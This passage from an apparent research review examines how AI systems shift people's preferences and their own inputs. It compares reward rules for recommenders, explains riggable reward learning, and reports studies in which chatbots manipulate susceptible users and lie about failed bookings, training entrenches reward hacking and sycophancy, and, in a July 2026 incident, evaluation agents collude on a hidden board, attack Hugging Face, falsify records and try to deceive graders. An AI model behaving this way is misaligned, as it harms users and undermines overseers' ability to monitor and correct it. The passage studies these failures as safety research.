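The paper compares eight rules. The table applies them to Bob over ten steps, starting from his natural state, with totals calculated from the payoffs above. In cells with two numbers, the first is natural Bob's total and the second is the conspiracy theorist's.

| Rule | Preferences that score each step | Never show | Always show | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
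| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | 100 | 800 | Always show |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 | Always show |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 | Never show |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | 100 | −1,000 | Never show |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at that step, but the policy may not alter how he develops | 100 | Ruled out | Never show |
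| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | 10 | −100 | Never show |
| Privileged reward | Those of a version of Bob that the designers choose | 100 / −1,000 | −1,000 / 1,000 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version Bob could become | 100 / −1,000 | −1,000 / 1,000 | Never show |

ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among these policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. For natural Bob, inaction is the best possible policy, so ParetoUD leaves no alternative to inaction.

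Real-time and final reward permit unwanted influence here. Under real-time reward, the gains from influencing Bob outweigh the initial loss of 100 from the third step onward, while under final reward a single step is enough to make influence worthwhile. Initial and myopic reward do well only because Bob starts in his natural state. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, both would have the system keep him one. Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, because he would ask for more of the same.

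Real-time reward can even favor a policy that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, inaction is worth 5 and influence 0 in the original cognitive state, while inaction is worth 25 and influence 20 in the influenced one. Inaction is better in both states, but over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person until the last step earns 185, because influence keeps them in the state where both actions earn more. The rule assumes that rewards for different versions of a person can be measured on one scale, which philosophers dispute.

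Carroll and colleagues claim that all eight rules either err toward unwanted influence or are impractically cautious. Several rules get Bob's case right, so the paper needs other examples to support this claim. In one, clickbait pleases readers at first but destroys their trust. Initial reward and natural shifts reward both favor endless clickbait, because they score every item by the preferences of a reader who has never been disappointed by it. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under natural shifts reward, the system pushes him to become one. This failure is less convincing, since he wanted to write even at the cost of his happiness.

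The evidence that constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are too cautious is weaker. The paper doesn't rate either rule's result as undesirable in any of its five main examples. The closest case is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she doesn't want a nudge, but when she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Under both rules, the trainer doesn't nudge her, which the paper rates as roughly acceptable because a nudge might be paternalistic. The claim that these rules are too cautious therefore rests mainly on a general argument that tutors and therapy chatbots are valuable because they change people.

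ParetoUD also isn't consistently cautious. If Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, ParetoUD has the system encourage one of the careers. In another example, it has the system make a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, which the paper describes as hard to assess. The claim is best read as a set of counterexamples showing that no rule works everywhere. Nobody has shown how often each rule fails.

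Diana's payoffs and transitions are identical to Bob's, so anyone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana must reject every rule based only on payoffs and transitions. One can answer that a fuller description, covering for example how the change came about, would distinguish the two cases. The paper acknowledges that its argument partly depends on an incomplete description, but questions whether designers could elicit everything relevant from people.

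### Estimating and penalizing shifts in a recommender

To apply any of these rules, an evaluator needs to predict how a system will change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning this from records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. They use a neural network in place of the hand-written user response in the earlier news recommender example. The network is trained to infer users' preferences from their choices and to predict how those preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

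The experiment used 10,000 simulated interaction records, each ten steps long, with 7,500 of the records used for training. Preferences were directions on a circle, and engagement was higher when an item matched the user's direction more closely. Users whose preferences lay in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those parts.

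The study measured the engagement value of the chosen items in three ways: by users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed random items. It called the last of these "natural" preferences. Penalized recommenders learned to maximize the sum of the three measures, and the others only engagement by current preferences. These are the results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

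| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender drove users' preferences to one region of the circle, where the items they chose had negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented this but lowered engagement by about 30%, to below that of the unpenalized short-sighted recommender. The penalized system's sum is high partly because the system was trained on that sum.

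The penalized system still outperformed the unpenalized one when the recommenders trained on the learned user model instead. When tested on the simulated users, the penalized far-sighted system scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the systems correctly but understated the harm, estimating the unpenalized system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

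Carroll and colleagues had to simulate users because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly. The simulated users followed a model from economics in which people adopt preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and assumed that the form of the link between preferences and choices was known. The results therefore show that the method can work if real people are roughly like the simulated users, but not how much real recommenders change people's preferences.

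### Learning a target without steering it

A system may also learn its objective from people while it acts. It can then affect what it learns, even if the people stay the same. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that such learning should have. A learning process gives the probability P(R | h) that R is the right reward function, given the complete history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | e), which assigns reward functions to environments e, satisfies

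P(R | h) = Σ P(R | e) P(e | h), summed over environments e.

The agent then learns about its objective only by learning which environment it is in. Its actions can affect how much it learns about the objective, but they can't change the objective.

The weaker property is unriggability. Let R̄(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by P(R | h). The process is unriggable if, from any point on, the expected value of R̄(h) is the same for every policy. The agent then can't push its learning toward a particular objective on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse isn't true in general, but for every unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expectations by allowing a larger set of environments.

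In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, which brings a reward of 10, or a doctor, which brings 1. The same learning process can have different properties depending on how the parents would answer.

- If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the odds are even whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, so the process is still influenceable.
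- If the mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the objective by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent receives the reward for that side winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Both rewards remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

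Riggable processes are worse. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. An agent may also avoid learning. In a grid-world version where both parents would say doctor, the agent asked neither and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 on its own uncertain objective but −0.1 on the doctor objective, where 0.9 was possible.

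Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximize whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the function itself. If the agent is told instead to maximize the function the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing.

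For Bob, such a target would be what he would have wanted without the system, and nothing the system did to him would change it. The drawback is that people can't revise the target either. The paper warns that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to get a great deal right in advance.

### Measurements on real users

Experiments show that conversations with AI systems can change what people report valuing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with a language model for at most ten minutes moved participants' value priorities toward personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with a non-interactive AI control, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The paper describes the shift as temporary, and the study can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra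 time participants spent reflecting.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports more durable effects. Participants rated three times how immoral various acts were and how much punishment the acts deserved. Some were in conditions meant to make their judgments stricter or more lenient, and others were in a control group. The study suggests that the changes lasted because chatbots can tailor their arguments closely to each person, and that users may not notice the influence.

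When people change whom they turn to for support, this affects a system's future inputs as well as its target. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even when they had not chosen the AI at first. Participants in these laboratory experiments made their next choice immediately afterward, so the effect may have been short-lived.

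Evidence about recommenders in use is more indirect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on a temporary content moderation campaign on a platform. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from this behavior, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The study measured engagement, which can rise because people's preferences have changed or because the recommender has discovered preferences they already had. The evidence points to the recommender's adaptation rather than persuasion alone.

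Together, these experiments make it hard to defend the assumption that the base objective stays fixed for systems that talk to people. They don't show that a system trained to satisfy people learns to change them because doing so raises its score.

### Is there a neutral baseline?

The natural shifts reward, the penalty for recommenders and the counterfactual envelope all use what people would have wanted without the system as a baseline. Carroll and colleagues defend such a baseline because anyone who claims that a system influences people must say what the influence is relative to. A control group provides this comparison in an experiment, and a simulator can provide it before deployment. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but argue that the concept still helps in analyzing systems, and that designers should be especially careful about influence where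 inaction is especially hard to define.

"Without the system" can mean several things. Someone who doesn't use one recommender may use another, or read whatever their friends send. In the clickbait example, the paper treats ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes might show it by default, and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. The ideal baseline for the 2022 study would be how preferences develop when users have access to all content and can process it. The study uses the random recommender as a substitute, but that also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the engagement-maximizing recommenders.

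The choice of baseline can determine the agent's objective. In the grid world of Armstrong and colleagues, the counterfactual agent's default was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the correct career. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have defined it. These two defaults are equally simple, but they give opposite objectives when the mother says banker and the father says doctor.

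Even a precise baseline may be the wrong standard. People can develop in ways they regret without any help from AI, and a system tied to the baseline can't help them do better. Anchoring to past preferences is riskier still. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), stronger anchoring to historical preferences lowered the population's utility across varied conditions, although updating the AI's picture of its users faster could offset some of the loss. The paper also cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes weighing the values of past, present and future selves, though someone has to set the weights.

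A baseline is therefore well defined once someone specifies what replaces the system and for how long, but it isn't neutral. This matters less for measuring influence, where a study can report several baselines, than for defining alignment, where the system needs one target.

### What each approach would have to change

Specifying the environments requires the least change. The base reward R(τ) is already a function of the whole run, so it can account for people's preferences at every step. The evaluator has to model how people adapt and also choose a rule for whose preferences count. After that, policy regret works as before.

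In performative prediction, a loss based on how dissatisfied people say they are once the system is in use amounts to real-time reward. Under this loss, the performatively optimal system would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Avoiding this would require a loss that specifies which of Bob's preferences to use when scoring an outcome.

If a system has influenced the people who correct it, retraining fits the system more closely to their changed judgments. The guarantees described earlier don't cover this case, because they compare the system with one expert or one measure of utility. Retraining appears to handle a moving target best because it keeps collecting new judgments, but here it would also need judges whom the system hasn't influenced, or a record of earlier judgments with some authority over later ones.

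Retraining can also bring back incentives that designers thought they had removed. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximize the predicted length of the user's whole session. It optimizes only the next choice, but its predictions depend on what it will recommend later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system leads to the same policy as far-sighted reinforcement learning.

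Path-specific objectives, one of the methods for removing incentives, already work without a fixed target. They are a version of natural shifts reward and depend on its baseline. MONA would need an overseer whose standards the agent can't change.

Comparing objectives directly depends most on a fixed target, because a distance between L and B requires a single B. An evaluator could first choose a rule and compare L with it over whole histories, but the set of states would then be far larger. The evaluator would still have to choose a rule after measuring the distance from L to each version of a person's preferences. Bob's two reward functions are exact opposites apart from their scale and a constant, so a learned objective close to one is far from the other.

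## What language models and agents show about self-caused shift

Most of the evidence so far comes from small simulations whose designers programmed how users or environments respond. Language models provide evidence closer to practice because their outputs often become their inputs, through a conversation, stored notes or the data that trains the next version. The choice between definitions depends partly on how large and how fast these shifts are, whether anyone notices them and whether anyone can undo them.

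### Loops within a single session

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but its behavior can still change because the text it reads changes. In 2024 Pan and colleagues studied feedback loops in which a model's output changes something in the world and the result becomes the model's next input. Even without further training, such loops can lead to in-context reward hacking, in which a model gets better at satisfying a flawed measure of success while drifting away from the real goal.

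*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes a problem in self-refinement, where the same model writes an answer and judges it. The judgment becomes part of the input for the next version, so the answer can move toward whatever the judge overrates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, reports that the evaluation score can keep rising under repeated judging while the true quality falls.

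Overoptimizing a reward model produces the same pattern over a training run, but here it can develop within one session. Unless the model has changed something outside the conversation, the pattern should also be easier to undo, because a new session starts without the accumulated text.

*COBALT* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with some incorrect test cases. The models could change their code but not the tests, and even the latest models often adapted their code to the faulty feedback. Because the experimenters supplied the errors, the study measures how models respond to bad feedback, not how often they cause it.

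### Agents that keep what they write

An agent with a memory carries the feedback between its actions and its later inputs from one session to the next. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), repeated summarizing can make stored facts less accurate, and an agent can store a clumsy workaround as a skill and stop looking for a better one. Accumulated biases in memory may eventually move the agent's behavior away from its original instructions. The paper measures the loss of accuracy as the distance between E(M) and E(K), where M is the current memory, K is a trusted record of the facts and E turns text into a vector. This measurement requires a record that the agent has not edited.

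An agent that stores only its successful experiences can still become unsafe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save interactions with good feedback and retrieve them for similar requests, so they will also retrieve shortcuts that earned good feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that in one test, every model behaved safely without memory, but unsafe behavior appeared once the models could draw on past experience. In a customer-service scenario, particular incidents could trigger this change abruptly, so developers would not always see a gradual decline first. By contrast, the same paper found a cumulative decline when models trained on their own data.

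*SEABench* has the most detailed measurements. An agent works as a personal assistant with simulated emails, calendars and other records. After each task, it receives feedback on whether it completed the task, but never on safety. It may then rewrite part of its setup (its standing instructions, memory procedures or reusable tools), and later tasks start from the rewritten version. After five tasks, the experimenters switch off the rewriting and run five safety tests, each of which can be completed safely. A matched agent that never rewrote anything takes the same tests.

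The experiment used three models and 720 tests. Rewriting raised the completion rate from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the rewritten agents failed 316 safety tests and the matched agents failed none. The zero is misleading because the experimenters had searched for tests that the matched agents would pass. Across all candidate tests from the search, the rewritten agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the matched agents failed 833 (24%). Even this gap may overstate the difference, since the search revised the candidates to find cases where only the rewritten agent failed.

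In the selected tests, agents failed most often after rewriting their tools: 56% of the time, compared with 39% after rewriting their instructions and 37% after rewriting their memory. One agent had built a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

The experimenters also built a monitor that read one model's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs from agents that had rewritten their instructions or memory, but only 55% from agents that had rewritten their tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool.

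Developers should in principle be able to reverse these shifts by restoring the earlier files, because the model's weights do not change. Finding the harmful update is harder. *SEABench* attributes failures to the rewriting process as a whole, and tracing a failure to a single update would require a comparison agent that differs only in that update.

### Training on users' ratings

Other loops change the model's weights. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot whose users give its replies a thumbs up or down. Training on these ratings produces the next version of the chatbot, whose replies then supply the data for the next round.

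The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users described a harmful habit and wanted encouragement. In another, they asked the chatbot to book a ticket but could not see when the booking tool failed. Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

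In those runs, every user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the therapy setting susceptible and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when their backgrounds did not explicitly call them gullible.

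The therapy conversations contained only one reply, so the chatbot could not change a user and benefit later in the same conversation. It learned to exploit users as they were, and the shift occurred in the next round's training data. In another setting, users asked for advice about a risky action and acted on it, and the result affected how they rated the next reply. This comes closer to a system shaping its own inputs. The model learned to play down the risks, which made users more likely to take the action. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience after the harmful choice.

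The remedies tested had limited success. Harmful behavior persisted even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to a form of deception that is harder to detect, discouraging users from booking at all.

The model's reasoning was also an unreliable guide to its behavior. In that reasoning, the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never directly rewarded the reasoning. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and it could mislead a monitor like the one used in *SEABench*.

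These results are now dated and come from small models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The study included no real users. Williams and colleagues also trained models over conversations of up to ten steps, but harmful behavior did not increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiments show how a gameable rating can shape a model, but not how much more a far-sighted system would learn to do.

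### Training on self-generated labels

The feedback loop can also run without people. Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers when the wording of a question or the method of generating an answer changes. Many versions have the model produce answers, choose or revise some of them, and train the model on the results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how this training affects models that already behave badly.

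They first trained 108 models to show one of four faults:

- reward hacking, such as writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem;
- emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad advice leads to broader harmful behavior;
- sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a math problem;
- reliance on a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the fault again. Five used labels the model generated itself. The other two trained the model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue like the same prompt without the cue, by matching either its outputs or its internal activations.

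| Fault | Runs | Share of runs in which the fault decreased | Average change, matching activations | Average change, matching outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

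(The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but these counts add up to 682.)

One possible explanation is that some methods choose worse answers. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring of k answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the honest ones. The highest-scoring of three answers is then honest only if all three are honest, so the sycophantic share rises from 50% to 87.5%. If scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the share stays at 50%.

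In most of the experiments η was almost flat, so selection should have had little effect, yet the faults often changed a lot. For reward hacking in one 8-billion-parameter model, training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, worked about as well as choosing among several, or better. Africa and Mani infer that the shift in the training data was probably the main cause. The prompts stay the same, but the labels as a whole differ from the model's usual answers, whichever candidate the method selects.

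A control experiment limits this conclusion. Models trained on their own single most likely answers, without scoring or revision, showed less reward hacking in 70% of runs and less emergent misalignment in 80%, although emergent misalignment fell by only 0.8 points on average. Sycophancy also fell by an average of 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 7.8 when the model revised its own drafts and by 4.2 when it chose the answers it was most confident in. Self-labeling alone therefore seems to explain much of the improvement, and scoring, selection and revision the increase in sycophancy.

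Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a simple, stable strategy, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. In support, they report that labels from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the Llama base models but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. In exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking became more common instead of less common.

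As a side effect, the training raised the average score on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The researchers had deliberately given all these models faults, and other language models did much of the grading. The study did not test deceptive models. Africa and Mani expect such models to have a coherent fault of the kind that consistency training may strengthen.

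### Agents that produce one another's inputs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation began to produce much of what other agents read. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for other agents through a shared internal service.

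OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents, which operated with reduced safeguards, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

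In this loop between agents, one posted a discovery or a request, others read it and changed their plans, and their results became new messages. Each agent's inputs therefore depended on the other agents' policies as well as its own. One agent that took on a coordinating role sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. False information also spread, as when an agent wrongly predicted the timing of a wave of system resets and persuaded others to bring their plans forward.

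The shift was fast, with 53 agents posting 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. On July 11, after an agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems, participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%.

It was partly visible, but OpenAI did not stop it in time. Researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up such boards since at least May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The agents also made the record less reliable by deliberately falsifying records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, although all the cases METR found were small tests.

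Removing the changes to the environment did not stop the behavior. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the shared service, which erased an earlier message board. New agents started running on the evening of July 7, and within about 20 hours some of them were communicating again. The tendency to look for such a channel evidently did not depend on the old messages.

The incident provides much less evidence about the agents' learned objectives. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as showing an interest in the program that scored their tasks, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail, and the model that made them was one of the two that took part in the attack.

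An agent might have joined to get a passing score, to carry out requests from other agents, or to help its peers. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, which does not fit well with pursuing an individual score. But some of these agents reasoned that they had probably lost that chance already. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

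The investigation did not cover how training produced the behavior. If training rewarded whatever satisfied an automated scorer, then trying to fool the scorer may have been consistent with the base objective. If training rewarded only legitimate solutions, trying to fool the scorer would suggest that the learned objective differed from the base objective. Breaking the rules of an evaluation is therefore not enough evidence to diagnose pseudo-alignment.

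### What behavior in tests predicts

Evaluators use tests to predict what a system will do later, and therefore which situations it will create. These predictions fail if the system can tell tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in each. They can also fail if the system doesn't recognize tests but responds to a cue that the tests lack.

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In the therapy setting, when only 2% of users had been susceptible, the differences in scores disappeared entirely. Adding safety data to the training improved some scores, but the harmful behavior remained. Detecting it required testing the chatbots on conversations like those in training, which outside evaluators may not have.

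Sampling real users would help only partly. A random sample of 100 users from a population in which 2% are susceptible has an 87% chance of including at least one susceptible user (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87), but it would include only two on average. If the model treated those two badly and everyone else well, its average safety score would still be 98%.

The agents in the July incident knew they were in an evaluation, and their beliefs about how it was graded influenced what they did. They quickly found a way to derive the answers but did not expect this to be enough. They had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in an unintended way. Much of their work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to understand or deceive this grader. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check,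 so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria put the figure at about 50%. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. Ordinary users do not grade transcripts this way, so the same model might behave differently for them. But the investigation had no comparison group of agents that believed they were in normal use, so it does not measure how much recognizing the test changed their behavior.

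Tests can also be more permissive than deployment. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the evaluation overstated what the same agents could have done in production. Treating tests only as predictions of deployment also ignores the real harm this evaluation caused.

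### Which approaches the findings favor

The results on memory favor specifying environments instead of inputs, because a sequence of tasks can show what an agent will write into its own instructions, which a fixed list of prompts can't. *SEABench* comes close to the right comparison because both agents start from the same setup and take the same tests, but only one runs with updates it made earlier. The task sequences have to be long enough for abrupt changes to appear.

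The July incident supports the same approach but requires broader definitions of the agent and the environment. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the evaluator would have to count those copies as one agent, as in the earlier example of two copies on one server. The environment has to include the testing infrastructure, since the agents treated it as something they could act on.

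Retraining on the resulting distribution does worse. In the user-feedback experiments, each round of retraining made the model better at earning ratings that should not have counted as approval. The July agents did damage before any correction to their weights, so the low-stakes assumption failed. The consistency results are more mixed, because self-labeling often reduced a fault. They are a reason to measure the fault again after every round instead of trusting the process to correct it.

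Performative stability seems to be an especially weak requirement when a model labels its own training data. Suppose a model trains with the usual logarithmic loss on answers sampled from its own output distribution. No other distribution predicts those answers better on average, so every model is stable, whether honest or sycophantic. Scoring or revising the answers makes training favor some models over others, but not necessarily the honest ones.

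Removing incentives over future inputs would help with only some of these loops. It could remove the chatbot's incentive to push users toward a risky action for the sake of later ratings, but it would not help in the one-reply therapy conversations, where the bad advice earns its reward immediately. Even under a direct comparison of objectives, that chatbot might pass, because its base objective rewards seeking good ratings.

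A direct comparison would have been the most informative test for the July agents, but nobody could carry it out. METR had the raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs and still could not tell which objective the agents were pursuing.
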